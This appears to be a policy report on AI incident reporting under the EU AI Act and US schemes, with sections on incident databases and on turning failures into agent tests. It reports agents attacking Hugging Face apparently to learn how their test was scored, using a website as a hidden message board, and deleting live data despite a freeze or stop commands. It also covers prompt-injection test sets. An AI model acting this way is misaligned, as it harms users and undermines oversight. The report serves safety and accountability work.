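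| Deployers report on high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (Article 26) | 2 August 2028 |
| Developers of high-risk systems report serious incidents (Article 73) | On paper, apparently 2 August 2026; in practice, the same two dates as for deployers |
| Similar rules for AI in machinery, through machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under Article 55 until 2 August 2026, a year after the reporting duty began, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

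Article 73 seems to have kept the act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 26, but Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the preamble's explanation of the postponement doesn't mention it. However, the postponed Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, so developers have no high-risk systems to report on until those rules apply.

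The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards for high-risk systems and to countries' slowness in setting up their authorities. The lack of authorities is a good reason to postpone reporting, because somebody has to receive the reports. But reporting doesn't need to wait for the standards. A hospital can describe how a triage tool failed without one, and the people writing the standard could use the description. The United States collects crash reports on driverless cars without a driving standard, whereas the EU has tied reporting on high-risk systems to the dates of its safety requirements.

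Some systems may stay outside the reporting duty even after those dates. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. The original act set a compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could matter for public hospitals. An authority calculating an incident rate in 2028 would therefore have to exclude the exempt systems from both its incident count and its usage figures, or the rate would be too low.

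### Guidance that is still a draft

The act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. The Commission published draft guidance and a draft reporting template for comment on 26 September 2025, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have adopted a final version of either. The separate template for the most capable models is already in use.

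The draft would help with pooling in at least one way, because the European Commission (2025) wants its incident monitoring to match the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible. If it succeeds, analysts could compare the mandatory reports with incidents covered in the news, and use the overlap to estimate how many incidents went unreported.

### A triage tool that delays care

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to sort emergency patients by urgency. On 3 March 2028 the tool gives a low priority to a woman with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She waits four hours and suffers lasting kidney damage. The nurse at the desk notices nothing odd, because many patients get the same score. On 20 March a doctor reviewing the case finds that the tool ignored her low blood pressure and has done the same with other patients since its last update.

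The hospital tells the developer that day and then informs the authority. The developer has until 4 April to file its report. If the woman had died, the deadline would have been 30 March. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. No deadline covers the 17 days before the doctor noticed, when other patients with low blood pressure were also at risk.

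The template covers system identity, timeline, severity of the outcome and mitigation steps, according to AI CERTs, a training company. For this case, the entries might look like this:

| Part of the template | Entry | Use for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| System identity | Name and version of the tool | Groups incidents by tool and update |
| Timeline | Harm on 3 March, noticed on 20 March | Shows how long detection took |
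| Severity | Lasting injury to one patient | Separates injuries from deaths |
| Mitigation | Hospital goes back to the previous version | Suggests a precaution to other hospitals |

An authority could use these entries to count incidents and compare detection times. To compare incident rates, it would also need to know how many patients the tool had sorted. None of the four parts records how much the tool was used, and Article 73 doesn't require it. A developer with no serious incidents files nothing, so the authority can't tell a safe tool used on 2 million patients from one that has never been used.

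Even with that number, the rate would be of little use to a single hospital. If the tool caused 3 serious incidents per million patients, a hospital with 90,000 emergency patients a year would have one about every four years on average. The rate would be useful mainly for comparing developers whose tools run in many hospitals.

A hospital could learn more from how often its nurses overrule the tool. If they raise the priority of 1,500 of the 90,000 patients, the override rate is 1.7%. A jump to 4% after an update would be a warning, perhaps before anyone got hurt. The hospital would still have to check a sample of cases, since a low rate may only mean that the nurses have stopped questioning the tool.

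All this assumes that the tool isn't a medical device. Software that helps decide how urgently someone needs treatment often is one, in which case Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. The developer would report the woman's injury under the EU's medical device rules instead. This could help with a comparison rate, because the manufacturers' form under those rules includes the number of similar incidents and a measure of how many devices are on the market or in use. The Commission could copy that part of the form into the AI template before finalizing it.

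### Using the year before the duty starts

The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies to prepare early, because the template is long and the deadlines are short. Companies need monitoring that can detect a serious incident, a procedure for responding and a way to preserve evidence. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

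A hospital could also start recording how many patients its tool sorts each month and how often staff overrule it. Article 26 will require deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for incidents that happen once every few years. Monthly totals need little storage and contain no personal data, so the hospital could keep them indefinitely. When the duty begins in December 2027, it would already have a year of figures.

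Authorities could test the draft template, for example by asking ten volunteer hospitals to fill it in for six months. This would show which questions people interpret differently while the questions are still easy to change. The driverless-car reports had this problem, as Waymo and Cruise gave different answers about who was operating an empty car.

By September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance, with a template, on how developers should monitor their high-risk systems after sale. The template is another opportunity to have developers record usage by month, country and software version. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan, so they could obtain the usage figures needed to calculate incident rates without a new reporting duty. However, the preamble describes the template as voluntary, so some developers may leave these figures out.

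### The first test: OpenAI and Anthropic

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026, compares how OpenAI handled three incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it didn't report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI also hadn't filed a formal report about the incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages.

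Independent security researchers had revealed the RubyGems incident the week before. They said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that the company couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI.

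OpenAI reported one of the three incidents. Its reporting could be 33% or 100% complete, depending on whether the other two were "serious", which the act doesn't make clear. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, because the one involving Hugging Face was its worst known incident. The AI Office could help every developer by publishing short, anonymous examples of what it does and doesn't expect them to report.

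Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably didn't, because the act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the attack happened during an internal test of an unreleased model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

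The choice of models supports Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion. One of the two models the agents ran on, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. OpenAI therefore already had reporting duties for that model. The company could still argue that the exemption covers the test itself, regardless of which models the agents used. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches also fits the attack better than any of the four harms in the act.

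If OpenAI had used only the unreleased model, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. That is awkward because developers test their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents from such tests, perhaps in the Code or in guidance on Article 55.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules, the AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information to general-purpose model developers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These channels could reveal incidents that a developer hasn't reported, as the outside researchers did with RubyGems.

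By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the attacks, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (dpa-AFX, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

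If a regulator has to ask how many incidents there were, it clearly doesn't think the reports it has received are complete. The answers could be more useful than the reports, because two companies have to answer the same questions about the same period. If the AI Office also asked how many agent runs each company had carried out, it could calculate incidents per run, which would be its first rate for comparing companies.

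The European Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" both companies, but the Commission had not announced a formal investigation as of 6 December. Bloomberg's sources expected one to open that month or in January. They also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly. That would be a different breach from failing to report, and OpenAI's report on Hugging Face wouldn't protect the company against it.

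### Near misses, shared causes and overlapping laws

The most serious objection to Article 73 is that it leaves out near misses. If the nurse had spotted the woman's low blood pressure and moved her to the front of the queue, the tool would have made the same error, but the developer would not have had to report it.

Other parts of the act cover some of these cases. Under Article 26, a hospital that realises the tool ignores low blood pressure must warn the developer and the authority even if nobody has been hurt. But the hospital first has to recognise a general risk, and one corrected score may not be enough to reveal it. The Code requests near-miss data only for the most capable models, and only when the near misses are connected to a serious incident. Authorities will probably see very few of the events that show which precautions work.

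Article 73 also fits best when one system causes one harm. Suppose one AI tool sends an ambulance late and another then puts the patient too far down the queue. Each developer could believe that the other's system caused the harm. Under the act, a reasonable likelihood of a link, even an indirect one, is enough to require a report, so both developers should report. The authority would then have to work out that both reports describe the same event.

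The opposite problem arises when one faulty update harms patients in five countries, because the developer has to report to five authorities. Those authorities must immediately pass the reports on to the Commission, which could then connect them. But a failure that can't be seen in any single patient's case may never be reported.

The 2026 amendment simplifies reporting for some systems. When the same company makes both the general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, it will usually report to the AI Office instead of national authorities. The AI Office must then inform the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. If a company represented in Ireland sells a hiring tool that discriminates against applicants in Portugal, the amendment requires the AI Office to tell Ireland's authority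 but doesn't mention Portugal's.

Companies also complain about having to report the same event under several laws. A failure that exposes patients' records may require a notice to the data protection authority within 72 hours as well as a report under the AI Act. Article 73 of the act reduces some of this overlap. If other EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty, the article requires the developer of a system in one of the listed high-risk uses to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

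Sending each type of incident to only one authority saves companies work but makes the data harder to use. For example, if a triage tool injured patients and also gave lower priority to patients from one ethnic group, the device regulator would learn only about the injuries and the AI authority only about the lower priority. Both problems might come from the same gap in the training data, but no one could connect them unless the authorities used the same name and version number for the tool and searched each other's records.

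### Who learns from a report?

Under the act, a report on a high-risk system goes from the developer to a national authority and on to the Commission. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them. The act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements, and Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision. They argue that most of the cost comes from producing the information, so once a company has done that, governments should pass it to whoever can act on it.

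A developer that finds its high-risk system doesn't meet the act's requirements must correct it and tell its customers, so other hospitals with the same triage tool should hear about the blood-pressure fault. But Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the makers of rival tools, which may have the same fault, or the hospitals that use those tools. It also doesn't require the Commission to publish regular anonymous summaries, as California must do from 2027.

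The Commission could still send out warnings without naming a company or revealing trade secrets. For example, it could write, "After an update, a triage tool stopped using blood pressure; check yours with these five test patients." A hospital could act on that warning the same afternoon.

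## Turning AI incident records into tests

A warning that includes five test patients is already a small test set. Writing a test set for AI agents requires a detailed account of what went wrong. Most public accounts of AI failures come from the news and lack that detail, but researchers have still used them to find gaps in existing tests.

### What the public collections hold

Four well-known collections gather or sort AI incidents without any legal duty to report behind them.

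| Collection | Where the records come from | Size | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News and public submissions, checked by editors | Incident numbers up to 1,618 (July 2026) | Developer, deployer, harmed parties, linked articles |
| OECD monitor | Automatic search of the news | About 17,048 incidents and hazards (September 2026) | Harm, severity, people affected, place |
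| AIAAIC | Public sources and submissions, checked by hand | 905 incidents (May 2024) | Sector, country, purpose, technology, harms |
| MIT tracker | Reports in the AI Incident Database, sorted by a language model | Depends on that database | Severity, cause, type of risk, EU risk level |

The OECD monitor is the largest because software finds its entries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. An AI model also writes the explanation of why each event counts as an incident or a hazard. The total therefore includes very different kinds of entries. In September 2026, one of the newest entries was a study in which AI agents in a simulation developed their own shorthand.

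People choose what goes into the AI Incident Database, and their choices also affect the counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. Many concerned Kosovo because Atherton had decided to look closely at local news there. Only 11 of the 148 were in the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

Whether AI incidents appear to be rising depends on the measure. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incident reports rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, but the OECD found that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news coverage grew faster than incident reports.

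The collections are also hard to combine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and found only six fields in common: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer. AIAAIC records the country and sector, which the AI Incident Database does not, but it has less detail on who was harmed.

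The MIT tracker adds consistent labels but no new facts. In a trial described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of ten incidents from the same reports. Their agreement score was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. MIT lists incomplete incident reports among the likely reasons.

### Why the news rarely shows the cause

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. They agreed with critics that news reports lack the technical detail developers need to avoid repeating a mistake. The database's editors have tried to get this detail by collecting responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. A response only has to acknowledge the incident, so the share of incidents with a response that explains the cause is probably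 even lower.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, also couldn't examine the components or controls of the systems involved in the 499 incidents they studied. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm, they assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the researchers treated this as the wrong decision because they couldn't find out whether it was.

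Official investigators can learn much more, but most AI incidents are never officially investigated. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The study was able to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational ones, because regulators had published their findings.

The companies involved in an incident usually know more about it than any journalist, but they have a strong reason to keep quiet. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that people suing a company can demand its written records of harm and use them in court. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to contribute, but after eight years they largely have not.

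In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework for AI incidents. According to McGregor, the framework has led to work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO, two international standards bodies. If the collections adopted it, analysts could combine their records without translating between different sets of fields. The framework wouldn't reveal causes by itself, because a journalist who doesn't know what permissions an agent had can't record them. It would help most with building tests if the companies had to fill it in.

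### A registry for agents

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled real failures of AI agents to compare them with tests. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic papers, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

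Each record links to a source and includes an exact supporting quotation. The researchers left out another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source for them. A quotation shows only that somebody made a claim, which may be false. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so nobody knows how often two reviewers working separately would have agreed.

The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but there was no evidence that any customer had lost data this way. A month later a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database. Kumar and colleagues count only the Replit case as actual harm.

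| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed so that the company could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, so it could benefit if companies decided that existing tests were inadequate. The paper comes with the data and code behind its figures, so others can check them.

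### Finding what a test set leaves out

Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a published test set. InjecAgent checks whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in what its tools return, such as the text of an email. The comparison has four steps, and a deployer could do the same with its own tests:

1. Choose categories that fit both real events and test cases. The registry uses twelve "attack surfaces", such as coding agents, browser agents and memory stores, and records whether an attacker set off the event.
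2. Sort the incident records into these categories.
3. Sort the test cases into the same categories.
4. Look for categories with real events but no test cases, and write new cases for them.

InjecAgent's 1,054 cases cover only three of the twelve surfaces: 434 involve workplace assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. All of them involve an attacker. The cases come from combining each of 17 tools with each of 62 attacks, so another tool would add 62 cases, all of which would also involve an attacker.

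InjecAgent has no cases without an attacker, while the registry has 92, though not all of these are comparable. The paper's breakdowns imply that 44 involved physical machines, which InjecAgent was never meant to test, rather than generative AI. In another ten, the AI didn't take the action itself. That leaves 38 failures by generative AI agents, 34 of which did actual harm, so the gap is still clear.

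To fill this gap, testers would have to vary the workload, the stored data, the agent's permissions and how it recovers from errors, without adding any malicious text. For example, a test could make a credential expire halfway through a task.

The number of recorded incidents depends on who publishes reports as well as on what goes wrong, so a deployer choosing which gap to fill first would do better to start with incidents that resemble its own use of AI than with those recorded most often.

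*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes one way to find past incidents relevant to a company's planned use of AI. A language model writes a short statement of what the AI system in each incident was for, and another for the system the company plans to use. Software then looks for the closest matches. A company that uses one coding tool can therefore find incidents involving a different one, which a search by product name would miss. The incident database mostly covers events that attracted media or academic attention, so a planned use with no matches may still be unsafe.

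### Why 24% is not a failure rate

A generative AI agent took the action in 336 of the registry's records, and 81 of these (24%) involved actual harm. This share depends heavily on who publishes, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures do harm.

| Records included | With actual harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without the largest source | 81 of 261 | 31% |
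| Without the ten largest sources | 67 of 166 | 40% |

The largest source is a security research site that supplied 75 records, none with actual harm. Leaving it out raises the share of records with harm by seven points, even though the agents are no more dangerous. The 40% figure depends just as much on which sources are included, so it isn't a corrected rate either. If researchers published 100 more harmless demonstrations, the share of all records with harm would drop to 81 of 436, or 19%.

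Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that agents ran, which no public source provides. If five wrongful deletions became public and all five did harm, the share that did harm would be 100% whether the agents had run a thousand tasks or 10 million. The registry also has only one record for each attack campaign, however many victims it had.

Comparisons within the registry can mislead for the same reason. Harm occurred in 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those on assistants. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosed flaws or research demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in all four assistant cases and in 13 of the 16 fully autonomous ones. These numbers are too small to show much, but they give no sign that autonomy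 makes a failure more harmful.

### From a confidential record to a repeatable test

Once a deployer knows which kind of failure its tests are missing, it has to recreate one. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, did this with confidential security records at Amazon's cloud business. They turned 129 incident patterns into 794 test cases. The incidents were attacks and false alarms in cloud systems, not AI failures, and the tests check how well an AI agent investigates them. But the method could work for AI failures too:

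1. **Remove the customer's identity.** Keep the order of events, the configuration and the kinds of log entry they produced.
2. **Build a copy.** Set up cloud storage, accounts and permissions like those in the original.
3. **Replay the events.** Carry out the same actions in the same order, but faster, so that the copy produces real logs.
4. **Write down the right answer.** Software matches each action to its log entries. Security engineers then add conclusions that a good investigator should draw and remove any that the logs can't support.
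5. **Make variants.** A language model changes details such as names, regions and timing. Engineers review every variant, and they rejected about 15%.

The agent recognised 461 of 475 attacks (97.1%) and correctly dismissed 234 of 319 false alarms (73.4%). The test needs both measures because an agent that called everything an attack would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Likewise, a test of whether agents wrongly delete data would need some cases where they should delete it.

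The results on how deeply the agent investigated are less reliable. The paper reports that the agent made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attack cases overall, but the highest figure for any type of attack is 61.2%. The overall figure can't be right if both cover the same cases.

The 794 cases are also not independent, because each pattern has about six variants. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the cases. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the cases were independent, but about 7 if all the variants of a pattern passed or failed together.

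Removing names from an incident record can remove the cause of the failure. Suppose an agent deletes a live database called "customers-test-final" because it looks like test data. If the anonymised version is called "database-7", the name no longer misleads, and most agents will pass the test. The replacement name should mislead in the same way, as "orders-test-final" would. Only someone who has seen the original can choose one well, and outsiders can't check the result.

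Speeding up the replay could have a similar effect, for example if the original agent went wrong only after working for many hours. A test also can't include evidence that the logs don't capture. Begimher and colleagues used logs of cloud account activity, which don't show what happens inside a machine. In attacks that ran malicious files, their agent found only 18% of the facts that required active investigation, compared with 41.9% for unauthorised access.

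SIR-Bench is unusual because it starts from real events. AgentDojo checks what an agent does to its environment, not just what it writes, but its 629 security cases are invented. Kumar and colleagues are trying to combine the two approaches, using registry records as starting points for automatically generated attack scenarios.

### From a deleted database to a precaution

In the Replit case, the user had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent still issued several destructive commands without asking for approval of each one. A tester could decide what to test from these facts, but would need to know more to rebuild the situation.

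*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information that investigators need. Testers need much of the same information.

| Field | What the test needs from the Replit case | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The exact instructions, including the wording of the freeze | User, Replit |
| Permissions | Which databases the agent could change, and with whose credentials | User, Replit |
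| Logs | Each command, reply and recorded reasoning step before the deletion | Replit, the model's developer |
| Safeguards | Backups, warnings and approval steps, and whether they worked | Replit |
| Versions | The model, its standing instructions and the software around it | Replit, the model's developer |

Users can publish their own instructions, but they usually can't see full logs or internal safeguards. In the registry, the agent's access to tools is unknown for all 487 records, and the sources for 390 of them don't establish whether a safeguard worked. A company may choose to explain these things, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion. Only compulsory reporting could supply these details for every incident the law covers, including those the company would rather not discuss. But the report form would have to require them, and the US state laws require far less.

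The company also has to keep the logs long enough. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange to have nothing stored. Anthropic took about four months to notice the first of its visa applications. If a deployer took that long, its 30-day logs would already be deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more serious. Because logs often contain personal information, they would put a redacted version in the report and keep the full one for investigators.

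With these details, a tester could build a disposable copy of the software, declare a freeze and give the agent a task that leads to an error. Deleting the live database would make the error go away. The tester runs this 200 times, then repeats it with one precaution at a time. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Setup | Live data deleted | Permitted work finished |
|---|---|---|
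| Original permissions | 12 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Agent told to ask before deleting | 5 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Agent can read live data but not change it | 0 of 200 | 171 of 200 |

Telling the agent to ask first may have helped, but a drop from 12 deletions to 5 could still be chance. Read-only access looks better. It led to no deletions in 200 runs, so the true rate in this situation is probably below 1.5%. Read-only access doesn't guarantee zero deletions, because the agent could find another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. The last column shows whether the precaution interferes with useful work.

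An experiment like this compares the same agent with and without a precaution, a comparison that incident records alone can't provide. If other deployers got similar results, that would be good evidence for adopting read-only access during a freeze as standard practice. The test wouldn't show how often agents delete data in ordinary use, since it puts them in a difficult situation every time.

### Will the test still work next year?

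Developers can train their models on any public test. An agent might then learn to recognise the Replit scenario without becoming more careful elsewhere. But if the agent really learns not to touch live data during a freeze, the test has done some good.

A tester can check whether an agent has learned something general or only the published cases by writing new variants and keeping them private. If an agent passes 98% of the published cases, a pass rate of 97% on the variants means it has probably learned something general, while 70% means it has probably learned only the published cases. The variants have to differ in more than names, or an agent that has memorised the originals will pass them too.

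MIT's researchers had this problem on a small scale when they improved the instructions for their language model using the same ten incidents on which they then scored it. They plan to hold back some incidents for later checks. A regulator that receives compulsory reports would have a steady supply of new cases that no developer had trained on, provided it kept some of them confidential. It would also have to store them securely. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they seem to have been mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

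Some failures have recurred in different products, which weakens another objection, that AI changes so quickly that old failures may not return. Atherton lists a case in which an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. This happened seven months after the Replit deletion, and the PocketOS deletion followed two months later. A test of whether an agent destroys data without permission would have been relevant to all three products.

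The objection is stronger for failures nobody has seen before. A test set built from incidents up to spring 2026 would probably not have included hundreds of agents coordinating an attack through a message board. Testers therefore need invented scenarios as well as real ones. They can run an old case less often once every current agent passes it, perhaps only after a major update, in case the mistake comes back.

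## Public disclosure, confidentiality and use by regulators

A tester who wants to recreate an AI failure needs to know what the agent did, which safeguard failed and when the company noticed. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts to show what the company knew and when. A company that expects its report to be used in court will write a vaguer one, or none at all. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who may see each report and how they may use it.

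### Two goals that pull apart

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each system by seven design choices. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots differs on nearly all seven from SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models.

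| Design choice | NASA's scheme | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Some of both learning and accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to a research agency | Developers, to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk got | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory, with fines |
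| Anonymity | NASA removes the name | The state knows the developer; the public doesn't |
| What happens next | Alerts and a public database | Yearly summary; possible fines |

Wei and Heim found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite choices. Pilots won't report their own mistakes to an agency that will fine them, but withholding their names from the agency prevents it from penalizing them. This finding describes existing systems and doesn't show that separate systems prevent more accidents. European aviation comes fairly close to combining the two goals, since authorities can order an airline to fix a problem but are not allowed to use the report to assign blame.

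Reporting to an enforcer can also prevent harm. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Companies may have taken more care once they knew they would have to report breaches. But where the law exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies used the exemption to avoid reporting even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

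### Who sees what

| Scheme | Recipient | What the public sees | Protection | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes | NHTSA, the regulator | Each crash, with the company's name and sometimes a redacted narrative | Business secrets | Crash rates for Waymo |
| Pilots' reports | NASA | Selected reports without names | No FAA penalty for most honest mistakes | Safety alerts |
| Pooled airline data | MITRE, a research organisation | Very little | No airline can see another's rate | Comparison rates |
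| English hospital reports | The NHS | Rates for each hospital trust | Hospitals anonymise the reports | Safety alerts |
| Nuclear inspections | INPO, the operators' institute | Nothing | Ratings stay private | Fixes at each plant |
| Toxic releases | EPA, the regulator | Yearly totals for each plant | Trade secrets | Public comparison of plants |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office | Yearly summary without names, from 2027 | Exempt from public records law | Nothing published yet |
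| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities, then the Commission | No regular summary required | Officials must keep secrets | Duty not yet in practical effect |

Reporting schemes that name companies mostly collect facts that outsiders can partly check, such as a crash on a public road, while confidential schemes collect admissions and opinions that outsiders might never learn about otherwise. Public nuclear event reports are an exception, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down, so an operator has much more to lose by hiding something than an AI company does.

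### When it pays to stay silent

A company that thinks only about money will report an incident if

chance of being caught hiding it × penalty for hiding it > added cost of reporting

Reporting an incident can cost a company money that it would save by keeping quiet, mainly through lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of being caught if it hides an incident, the fine is $1 million (the maximum in California for one violation of SB 53), and reporting would add $10 million in expected litigation costs, more than staying silent would. The expected fine for hiding the incident is only $300,000, so the company stays silent.

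| Change | Expected penalty | Added cost of reporting | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.3 million | $10 million | No |
| Fine rises to $35 million | $10.5 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Chance of being caught rises to 90% | $0.9 million | $10 million | No |
| Legal protection removes 80% of the litigation | $0.3 million | $2 million | No |
| $5 million fine, 60% chance and the same protection | $3 million | $2 million | Yes |

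Detection has little effect in the third row because this version assumes that a company caught hiding an incident still escapes the lawsuits. More realistically, the victims would find out and sue anyway. With a 90% chance of discovery, silence then saves only a tenth of the $10 million on average, so the added cost of reporting drops to $1 million. That is almost equal to the expected fine of $0.9 million, and above 91% the company would report. Better detection therefore raises the expected penalty and also reduces what the company can save through silence.

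Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena. A developer gains little by hiding its agents' attack when the victim can notice and investigate it. But if an agent escapes from a test and stops before it reaches anyone else, there is no victim to discover the escape, and even a large fine for failing to report it may have little effect.

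*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests a different kind of penalty for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. The scheme would already hold the money, so it wouldn't have to collect a fine, but someone would still have to notice if a developer hid incidents.

### What the calculation leaves out

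Fines are often the smaller part of the penalty, as Cruise found when California suspended its robotaxis.

A company can also avoid choosing between reporting an incident and hiding it by not keeping track of incidents. Wei and Heim cite research finding that firms sometimes deliberately keep fewer records when they fear lawsuits. A higher fine for hiding known incidents could make this worse, since a company can't report what it never logged. Any penalty for failing to report should therefore come with a duty to keep records.

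The inequality doesn't account for partial reports, such as the one Cruise filed, which left out the worst part. It also doesn't account for employees' own motives. Whatever the company's lawyers have calculated, an engineer may report because she thinks it's right or keep quiet because she fears for her job.

Reporting may also reduce a company's legal risk. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national AI incident database, makes this argument in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A company that joined a reporting scheme, learned from other firms' incidents and improved its systems would have written evidence that it had acted reasonably. This is plausible for a company that acted on what it learned, but the same records would help a plaintiff suing a company that had read about a fault and done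 nothing.

### Keeping a report out of court

In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if plaintiffs couldn't obtain the reports through the courts. Physicians may not act as they said they would, and an AI company's lawyers may be harder to persuade. But fear of lawsuits is common enough in other fields that lawmakers have tried to address it.

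The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send accounts of errors and near misses to approved patient safety organisations, which analyse them. A patient who sues generally can't obtain these accounts or use them as evidence, but can still get the medical record and question the staff. The privilege therefore mostly protects the hospital's analysis of what went wrong rather than the underlying facts.

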